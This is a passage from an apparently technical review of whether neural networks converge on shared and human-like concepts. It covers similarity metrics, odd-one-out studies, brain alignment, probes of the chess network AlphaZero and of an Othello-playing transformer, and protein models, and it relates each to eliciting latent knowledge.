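*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that the important distinction, at any scale, is between which items are related and how far apart they are. To compare relations across a whole gallery of items, the paper builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that joins every item with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance would predict, and the overlap generally rose with model size.

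They then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight if the models disagreed about its length. At a moderately strict setting, where a 10 per cent disagreement cuts the weight to 0.39, the neighbour score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the tree score to 35 per cent. The weighting itself lowers the scores somewhat, but the trend with model size also flattened as the setting became stricter.

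The evidence that models agree across the whole gallery is weaker than it looks, because most of the links they share only connect an item to its nearest neighbour. The tree always includes these links, since it joins all the items with the smallest possible total distance. Shi and colleagues found that they made up about 88 per cent of the links that two models shared. The number of other shared links was usually above chance, but had no established trend with model size.

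Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why different models might give an item the same neighbours but different distances to them. They assume that each item has a small set of attributes, that every good model represents the same attributes as directions, and that models differ in how strongly they weight each one. Two items that share many attributes will then be close in every model, although the distance between them will vary.

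To support their explanation, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on many models and found that the resulting features often agreed across modalities better than the original activations did. However, Heap and colleagues' results on untrained networks leave open how much of this agreement comes from the inputs. Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, which they attribute to noise that shrinks as a model sees more examples. If the same holds for concepts in general, models will agree least about rare events, such as an unusual way of stealing a diamond.

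### More alike before training

Shuffling the matches tests whether two models' representations are more similar than chance would predict. To test whether training produced that similarity, researchers also need to compare untrained models.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared representations in trained and untrained models, using 14 language models and 800 questions about maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. The neighbour score at k = 5 was also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer architecture, and that training makes models' representations less similar.

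The size of the gap is uncertain. Their CKA scores aren't calibrated, and 0.612 is hard to reconcile with the scores they report elsewhere for trained models, which are 0.83 on easy questions and 0.90 on hard ones. The result also covers only language models, all of which read the same questions, so untrained models could agree by passing on similarities in the wording. This is a less likely explanation for agreement between images and captions, because an untrained vision model and an untrained language model share no wording.

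Usama and Chang also found that agreement depends on the layer. They divided each model at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be right. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A translation between models that works in the layers that process the question may therefore fail in the layers that work out the answer.

### Translation without matched examples

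If two models share a structure, it should be possible to translate between them. Huh and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues, who used a single linear map to connect a vision model to a language model well enough for the language model to caption images. But researchers usually learn such maps from matched examples, which people have to supply.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, developed a method called vec2vec that needs no matched examples. It translates between embeddings, the vectors that different models produce to summarise a piece of text. An input adapter A₁ takes an embedding from the first model into a common space, a shared network T processes it, and an output adapter B₂ turns it into an embedding for the second model:

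F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))).

A second translator, F₂, maps the second model's embeddings back to the first's. The two are trained so that F₁'s translations are hard to distinguish from the second model's real embeddings and F₂(F₁(x)) is close to x. Dar (2025) pursues the same goal with linear transformations in *mini-vec2vec*.

Successful translation between two models' embeddings without matched pairs is the strongest practical evidence for shared structure, because the translator has to rely on the overall shape of the two collections. Such a translator might also be useful in ELK. If people had already labelled concepts in one well-studied model, it might carry the labels over to a new one.

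However, the shape of the embeddings has to be irregular enough to determine the correct translation. Suppose both models had two clusters of identical size and shape, one for diamonds and one for replicas. A translator that swapped the clusters would turn every diamond into a replica, but it would still meet both training goals, because its output would look like the second model's embeddings and translating back would recover the originals.

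The method also translates between text models, which is easier than translating between images and text. Koepke and colleagues argue that results on matching models without paired examples come from restricted settings, such as image collections with 100 categories, and don't scale to realistic mixtures of images and text. A vector that summarises a passage may also leave out much of what a model computes to make its prediction.

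### Agreement with people

These scores don't use human judgements, so two models could have a neighbour score of 1 and share an arrangement that nobody would recognise. Landau and Keren add that similarity scores can't solve the disjunction problem, which is the problem of determining exactly what a state represents. If two predictors both place a diamond next to a perfect replica, they may share only a representation of how the stones look.

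Models can also agree because they are wrong in the same way. Usama and Chang found, using both CKA and the neighbour score, that language models were more alike on questions most of them got wrong than on questions most got right. The difference was clear for science and popular misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for maths.

When models share human concepts, the cause may be people's choices about training data and design. Koepke and colleagues expect broad agreement between image and text representations simply because the training data overlap on the internet. Even a vision model trained without captions learns from photographs that someone chose to take and upload. The captions in these tests contain only what people thought worth mentioning, so the tests could easily miss a concept that both models had and people lacked. Huh and colleagues add that researchers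 often try to build systems that think and perform like people, which could produce convergence on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Comparisons with human judgements and brain recordings can directly test whether models represent things as people do, but they can't rule out that the models learned to do so from human descriptions in their training data. Models of molecules and materials are more useful for ruling that out, because their training data depend much less on how people describe the world.

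## Comparing networks with human judgements and brains

Psychologists study human concepts by asking people which things are alike, and researchers can give a network the same task. They can also compare a network's activations with recordings of brain activity.

### The odd-one-out task

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), which introduced a method for analysing such choices, uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair, perhaps because both are manufactured.

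Much of this research uses THINGS, a database of images of 1,854 everyday objects. They form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and researchers have collected 4.7 million human judgements, which cover less than half a per cent of them. To predict the rest, they fit an embedding that gives each object i a list of non-negative numbers xᵢ. The probability that i and j are the most similar pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

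exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)].

Fitting makes the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most of the numbers to zero. Suppose the suit is (2, 0), the car (1.5, 0.5) and the flamingo (0, 2). The dot products are 3 for suit and car, 0 for suit and flamingo, and 1 for car and flamingo, so the flamingo is the odd one out with probability 0.84.

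Researchers name each dimension afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for the human dimensions, including "metallic or artificial", "food-related" and "red".

### Sixty-six dimensions

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models. They gave GPT-3.5 a short description of each object and Gemini Pro Vision photographs. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

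The researchers fitted an embedding to each model's choices and kept 66 dimensions to match the human embedding, so the equal number of dimensions is not a finding. People do not always give the same answer to the same triplet, which limits how accurate any embedding can be.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out choices predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated limit | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
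| Dimensions easy to interpret | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions matching a human one | 31 | 42 | – |

Dimensions fitted to random representations were uninterpretable, so the fitting procedure doesn't produce interpretable dimensions by itself. But the standard for a match was fairly loose. Two dimensions matched if their correlation was above 0.4, and at 0.4 one accounts for only 16 per cent of the variance in the other.

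Many of the differences reflect the input each model received. People had dimensions for red, white and black, while GPT-3.5, which was given descriptions of the objects, had none for colour. The models also made some finer distinctions, such as separating livestock from wild animals. People know these categories too, so the mismatch is mild, but a test that used familiar objects and models trained on human text was unlikely to find categories that people wouldn't recognise.

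A model's answers may also match human judgements more closely than its activations do. Du and colleagues estimated similarities between 48 objects from the answers of a smaller open model, Qwen2-VL, and these correlated at 0.70 with human similarities. Similarities computed from its image features correlated at only 0.42, but those features came from the part of the model that processes images, so later layers might do better. For Llama 3.1, which reads only text, the corresponding correlations were 0.51 and 0.49. Human-like answers alone are therefore weak evidence that a reporter's task would be easy.

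### Naming a concept from its description

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, studied activations directly using a reverse dictionary task. The model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and supplies the word. The prompt begins with examples of descriptions paired with words. The researchers took the activation just before the answer as the model's representation of the concept.

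LLaMA3-70B correctly named 79.5 per cent of the THINGS concepts from their descriptions after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24. To test whether the model was only copying, the researchers included the description it had to name among the examples, but paired it with a meaningless symbol. When this was the only example, the model repeated the symbol. With more correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

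Similarities between the model's activations predicted 63.2 per cent of human odd-one-out choices, close to the estimated limit of 67.7 per cent. Older word vectors predicted 48.1 per cent. The people had judged photographs, while the model received only written descriptions. Its activations also predicted human ratings of properties such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and property. The activations and the human embedding differed most on colour, followed by texture and shape.

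This is good evidence that familiar concepts can be recovered from activations with little computation. Xu and colleagues caution that a model doesn't necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text.

### Where vision models depart from people

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the odd-one-out method to VGG-16, an image classifier. They used the dot products of its activations to choose the most similar pair in each of 20 million triplets of images. The resulting similarities correlated with human ones at 0.55. Most of the dimensions underlying people's choices concerned what the objects are, while a larger share of the network's concerned how they look.

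Common interpretability methods, including heat maps of the relevant parts of an image, generally supported the names people had given to the network's dimensions. One of these dimensions seemed to represent animals. But comparing it with the animal dimension found in people showed that it had very low values for some pictures of animals and high values for some pictures of cages and mesh. The network and people also often made the same choice based on different dimensions.

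Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested several vision models on three kinds of triplet: objects from very different categories, objects from the same category, and two objects from one category with one from another. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority of people, before and after training to match human judgements. Guessing would score 33 per cent.

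| Triplet | Before | After | Agreement among people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models were worst at broad comparisons. One classifier, for example, placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. To correct this, the researchers fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from one large model's activations to human choices on THINGS. They used the adjusted model to label ten million new triplets, then trained the other models on those labels.

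The adjusted model reached 61.7 per cent on THINGS, where the limit was about 67 per cent. A simple map was enough to recover much of the human arrangement, which is encouraging for ELK. However, fitting the map required a large set of human judgements, which wouldn't exist for unfamiliar concepts. The models trained on the new labels aren't evidence that networks develop human concepts by themselves. But they classified images better from a single example per class in 32 of 40 tests, which suggests that human groupings are useful for classifying images.

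A fixed arrangement of objects also doesn't account for context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) predicted human choices better by weighting features differently depending on the other objects in the triplet.

More capable models are not reliably more human-like. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) asked 45 models to identify objects from 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those matched people in which silhouettes they got wrong as closely as people matched one another. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the four. The comparison used only ten observers, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between accuracy and human-like errors is wide. Models that did well on this task often did much worse on other tests of how people group objects.

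*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for features from sparse autoencoders. People saw images that activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, features from a standard classifier scored 86 and those from four general-purpose vision models of similar size scored 71 to 80. Models whose similarities agreed with people's on broad categories had more understandable features, but agreement on fine distinctions showed no such link. These correlations are suggestive at best, because they come from only six models.

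### Monkeys, children and abstract tasks

*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 networks with macaques, US adults and children, and Tsimane adults. The Tsimane are an Indigenous farming and foraging people in Bolivia, and those in a related experiment had little formal education, according to Live Science's *Monkeys have a basic intuition for geometry, study suggests*. Each participant or network saw a sample and chose the option that matched it. The tasks covered visual and semantic similarity, the regularity of shapes, and relations between things.

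As the tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices diverged further from those of human adults. The networks' internal similarities still shared some structure with every human group. *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), an account of the same research, reports that larger networks sometimes did better on geometry and relations, but that size could reduce their agreement with people about meaning.

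*Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that gave a similar result. People and monkeys had to find the one altered shape among six. People did better when the original shape was regular, but regularity made no difference to the monkeys. A neural network fitted the monkeys' behaviour better, while a model that used explicit symbols fitted the people's better.

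Language may explain part of this difference. Wang's *Visual Categorization* discusses a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which three monkeys learned to sort pictures into two groups. If a flamingo belongs in one group and a tuna in the other, the rule might be birds against fish or fliers against swimmers, and only a new case such as a penguin shows which rule the learner has adopted. The monkeys correctly sorted new pictures of living and non-living things, and of large and small objects, but failed to separate objects from Eastern and Western cultures, which people did easily. Overall, the monkeys' behaviour was closest to that of networks trained on images alone, while people's was closest to that of networks trained to match images with language.

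So a learner can acquire some broad categories from visual experience without language, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. Categories that depend on culture seem to need more than visual experience. But the networks "trained on images alone" are an imperfect control, because some are classifiers that learned from labels people had chosen.

### Predicting brain activity

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. In 22 of the studies, researchers gave people and a model the same material, then fitted a linear regression to predict each voxel's response from the model's activations. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

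A regression can give a perfect score even if the model and the brain organise things differently. For example, if a model has one number for furriness and another for whether something is an animal, and a brain region responds only to animals, the regression can predict the region's response perfectly by using only the second number.

| Object | Model: furry | Model: animal | Brain response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
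| Dog | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Fur coat | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Snake | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regression can give zero weight to the first number and predict the brain response perfectly from the second. But in the model, the dog is much closer to the fur coat than to the snake, while the brain region responds alike to the dog and the snake. The correlation between the model's distances and the brain's is about −0.5. The regression would still predict the responses to new objects correctly, so testing on them would not reveal the difference.

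Du and colleagues used both kinds of comparison. When they compared patterns of similarity, GPT-3.5's dimensions matched brain activity about 60 per cent as well as the human dimensions did, and Gemini's about 85 per cent as well. With regression, GPT-3.5 reached 90 per cent and Gemini nearly equalled the human dimensions. The brain recordings used different photographs, so the researchers had to estimate each photograph's dimensions from CLIP's features. Some of the match may therefore come from CLIP, although the human and Gemini dimensions matched the patterns of similarity in brain activity better than CLIP itself did.

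Regression also makes the effect of model size hard to judge, because larger models usually give it more numbers to predict from. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rose with the logarithm of model size. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the benefit of size shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Given Lin and colleagues' control, López-Cardona and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that larger and better models tend to match brains more closely.

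The case for combining images and text is somewhat better. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* cites evidence that language-model embeddings of captions match brain responses to the corresponding pictures, and that aligning visual and linguistic representations improves predictions of those responses. Gemini's advantage over GPT-3.5 also supports this case, though the two models differ in more than their access to images. Xu and colleagues' text-only representations even predicted some activity in V1, an early stage of visual processing, probably because objects of the same kind often look alike.

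### Beyond everyday objects

THINGS contains concrete objects with common names in American English. Agreement on these objects is weak evidence of whether a network separates things that people rarely need to distinguish. Almost anyone asked to pick the odd one out from a diamond, a glass replica and a brick would pick the brick, whether or not they knew that one of the stones was fake. The poorer match on relations and shape regularity is another reason to expect less agreement in unfamiliar domains. However, those tasks also test reasoning, so the models may have had the right concepts and failed to apply them.

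Networks trained on different data give some idea of how much of their resemblance to humans comes from human descriptions. Du and colleagues found hardly any dimensions based on meaning in SimCLR, a vision model trained without labels or captions. Yet DINOv2, also trained without them, had the highest agreement with human judgements of Muttenthaler and colleagues' original models when comparing very different categories, at 57 per cent. A classifier trained on human labels reached only 36 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was trained on text and images, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models.

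Some of the resemblance therefore arises without human labels or text, and training on them doesn't make it complete. DINOv2 learned from photographs that people took, so its result doesn't show which categories a network would form from data that people had no part in selecting.

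## Board-game networks trained without human games

A chess network can learn entirely from games it plays against itself, unlike a vision model trained on people's photographs. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out two weaknesses in earlier findings of human concepts inside networks: the networks had seen only human-made data, and none was better than people at its task. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, started with random parameters, never saw a human game, and learned to play chess better than any person.

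Training without human games doesn't remove all human influence, because people invented chess. The rules define check and checkmate, so any strong player has to keep track of them. But the rules don't specify how many pawns a queen is worth or when a king is safe, and people took centuries to work out much of what they know about these questions.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favours and the results of the games.

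In the version of their study published in 2022, McGrath and colleagues examined the network without the search. They wrote functions to detect 116 human concepts, such as whether a player has both bishops, and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written evaluation rules. They trained a linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 main layers, and repeated this at many points during the network's million training steps.

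The positions came from 100,000 human games, and the test sets for numerical concepts had 30,000 positions. For these concepts, the score was the share of variation that the probe explained. For yes-or-no concepts, it was accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and 90 per cent accuracy scores 0.8. Probes on the raw position and on the untrained network served as controls.

Probes of the trained network recovered many of the concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. Many concepts were hard to recover until about 32,000 training steps, after which the probes' scores rose quickly. Scores typically increased over the first ten layers and then levelled off. But the score for whether a player could be checkmated on the next move kept rising all the way through the network, which suggests that the later layers calculate at least one move ahead.

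Piece values provide evidence that depends less on human labels. McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts AlphaZero's estimate of the outcome from the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the weight for a knight is three times the weight for a pawn, the network in effect values a knight at three pawns. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the conventional chess piece values, although nobody had given those values to the network or the formula.

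More subtle concepts, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), contributed substantially to the estimate only from about 32,000 training steps. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude understanding of material (the total value of the pieces) and that king safety was the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps.

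### What the chess probes missed

Some of Stockfish's concepts fitted AlphaZero poorly. Stockfish's threat score became easier to predict from the network early in training, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. After 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers. Probes could predict its "imbalance" score from early layers but not from the last layer before the network splits into its two outputs. The imbalance score also had almost no weight in AlphaZero's estimate of the game's outcome.

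A probe may fit poorly because the network judges positions differently from Stockfish, in a way that any chess player can understand. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe's predictions of Stockfish's overall score were most wrong. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured as part of an exchange. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its evaluation rules can ignore an imminent capture. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network probably has to anticipate the capture when judging who is winning.

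The later layers are less well understood. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into components without using labels, and most of the components from those layers remained unexplained. The unexplained components could represent familiar ideas missing from the list of concepts, steps in choosing a move, or ideas that people don't have.

Separate training runs developed human concepts in much the same way but could end up favouring different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four runs gave one of Black's replies probabilities of 89 and 93 per cent, while the other two gave a different reply 86 and 89 per cent. Many experts consider the two replies equally good, so networks that play well can apparently share concepts and still favour different moves.

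Probes fitted on normal games may also overstate how well a network represents a concept. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) fitted probes for six strategic concepts in a chess model and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Accuracy fell by between 4 and 11 percentage points. Fitting new probes on Chess960 positions lowered accuracy further for three of the six concepts, so the drop was not only due to the old probes having learned the wrong direction. McGrath and colleagues' test positions all came from human games, so their results also leave open whether accuracy would fall on less familiar positions.

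### The Othello board in other coordinates

A smaller network, trained on Othello, shows how easily researchers can mistake a familiar concept for an unfamiliar one. In this game, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. It saw only the names of squares, such as "A4", and had no information about the rules, the board or which squares are neighbours. One version trained on human championship games, and another trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it had no human strategy to copy. The second version's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. When the training data excluded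 one of the four possible first moves, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so memorising games can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the activations by classifying each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. The error rate of nonlinear probes fell to 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. The trained network seemed to represent the board, but in a form that linear probes couldn't read accurately.

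In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

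A linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only compute am + bt + c, which would have to be positive when m and t are equal and negative when they differ. But the two scores that should be positive add up to 2c, and so do the two that should be negative, so 2c would have to be both positive and negative. Just over half of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest would be right about 76 per cent of the time, which is close to the accuracy of the linear probe for black and white.

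Editing the network's activations confirmed that it uses this board representation. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the output of their nonlinear probe changed for a chosen square. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the changed board, even if no real game could reach it. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer. In 1,000 tests of changing a disc's colour, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. Some of the network's attention heads also attend only to every second move, which makes sense if the network keeps track of "mine" and "yours".

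Later studies support the basic finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reached 99.5 per cent accuracy with a linear probe for "mine" and "yours", and the probe worked even on a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven kinds of language model on Othello and reported more direct evidence that they learn the board.

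*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the general lesson that a model's variables may not be the ones researchers expect. For eliciting latent knowledge, this means that a failed linear probe is weak evidence of ontology mismatch. Here, translating the network's terms into black and white takes one multiplication per square. But the probe's failure did not reveal the right labels, so someone had to think of them. That was feasible for a game with three possible states per square. It would be much harder for a predictor of the whole world, which can be described in enormously many ways.

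### One board or many local rules

The network may not always compute the whole board state before choosing a move. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which probes could read every square correctly with the earliest layer at which the network had found all the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes found the legal moves at an earlier layer, and this happened more often towards the end. With few empty squares left, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough, such as checking whether a square is empty and surrounded by the right kind of disc. Edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board state and a simpler rule.

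A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (cited in *From States to Dynamics*, 2026), describes the network as having learned a collection of rules of thumb. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for neurons that follow such rules, but it also describes the network as first updating a board and then using it to find legal moves. The two accounts are compatible if the network uses the rules of thumb to compute the board.

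A probe could be 99.6 per cent accurate whether the network finds trapped discs with a single procedure or with a large collection of local rules. People could trust the probe further in the first case, because a single procedure would work on any board. Local rules could give the right answer on almost every board from training and still fail on an unusual combination that no rule covers.

### Looking for concepts absent from human games

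"Mine" and "yours" are ordinary human concepts, but the unexplained components in AlphaZero might not represent such concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that chess players lack.

Researchers ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games and on positions from grandmasters' games. For each set, they calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In a layer that helps to choose moves, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544, respectively. The ranks of the raw positions were nearly equal, at 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games.

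Schut and colleagues use rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. It is very rough because a direction counts fully toward the rank even if the activations barely vary along it. The network also trained on games like its own, so it may simply distinguish positions from such games more finely than positions from human games.

To find candidate concepts, they chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which is a large difference at AlphaZero's level. They then compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and inferior lines, the method looks for a vector v that

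minimises ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. (A vector of zeros would satisfy this formula, so in practice the method also needs some minimum margin.) Suppose the preferred line's activations exceed the inferior line's by (1, 2) after one move and by (−1, 1) after two. The vector (0, 1) gives differences of 2 and 1, so it is a candidate. The vector (1, 0) gives 1 and −1, so it isn't.

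Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The vectors at layer 19 satisfied the constraints on 99 per cent of new examples for types of piece and 92 per cent for strategic themes, but only 76 per cent for Stockfish's concepts. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a strategic theme could also improve its results on puzzles about that theme. This is causal evidence, which McGrath and colleagues' probes did not provide.

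Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- Teachability: the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version on positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to copy the final version's choices on some of these positions and tested it on others. It had to learn more than it did from random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
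- Novelty: they tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions in human games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1 per cent.

Only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Even these are novel only in the sense that human games represent them less well, since a player may understand an idea but rarely have the chance to use it.

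### Teaching four grandmasters

According to the 2023 preprint, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave were the four players who tested the concepts. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random, and never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

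| Player (anonymised) | Before studying | After studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because it would be about 0.32 even if the gains varied as little as these counts allow. With that larger error, the result would still be suggestive, but nearly half of the total gain came from one player.

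Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and describe no control group. The players may have improved because they learned to expect strange moves, or because the later puzzles happened to be easier. The researchers think top players are less susceptible to the first effect, since they always look for unobvious moves. A better test would have other grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games, just as the researchers trained the earlier version of the network on random positions for comparison. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used similar controls when teaching simpler chess tactics, with one condition that gave no explanations and another that gave placebos. But the scores in Schut and colleagues' study may understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

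One concept shows what the grandmasters may have learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for two less valuable pieces, which works only because Black's king is weakened. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

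Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are old ideas. What is new is how AlphaZero combines them and when it evaluates them as worthwhile. Schut and colleagues suggest that it gives less weight to material than people do and more to space and active pieces. They could show players examples of this concept but only partly describe it, and they admit that it isn't obvious what its puzzles have in common.

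Been Kim, one of the researchers, returned to this work in a November 2026 MIT Technology Review excerpt from a book by Grace Huckins. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the excerpt reports that the players' comments suggested some explicit understanding, but that it is hard to judge how complete that understanding was. It adds that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they couldn't explain to their colleagues. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, but thinks other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break these solutions into manageable pieces.

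Chess is unusually suited to teaching by example, because players have good reason to trust the moves of a program as strong as AlphaZero and can follow its lines on a board. The SmartVault's overseers would not have that advantage, because they could learn to recognise an unfamiliar kind of tampering from examples only if they already had a trustworthy way to tell which scenes contained it.

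## Protein, genome and cell models

Unlike the rules of chess, which people invented, the regularities in proteins, genomes and cells come from chemistry and evolution. Biologists have spent decades cataloguing these regularities in databases. Researchers can therefore train a network on raw biological data, then compare its features with a list of human concepts not used in training.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a word. ESM-2, a family of such models from Meta, learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Its training data includes no structures or written descriptions. Even so, the review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that in some attention heads of protein language models, up to 63 per cent of the strongest links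 connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3 per cent by chance. The review cautions that this is only a correlation.

### Matching features to a database

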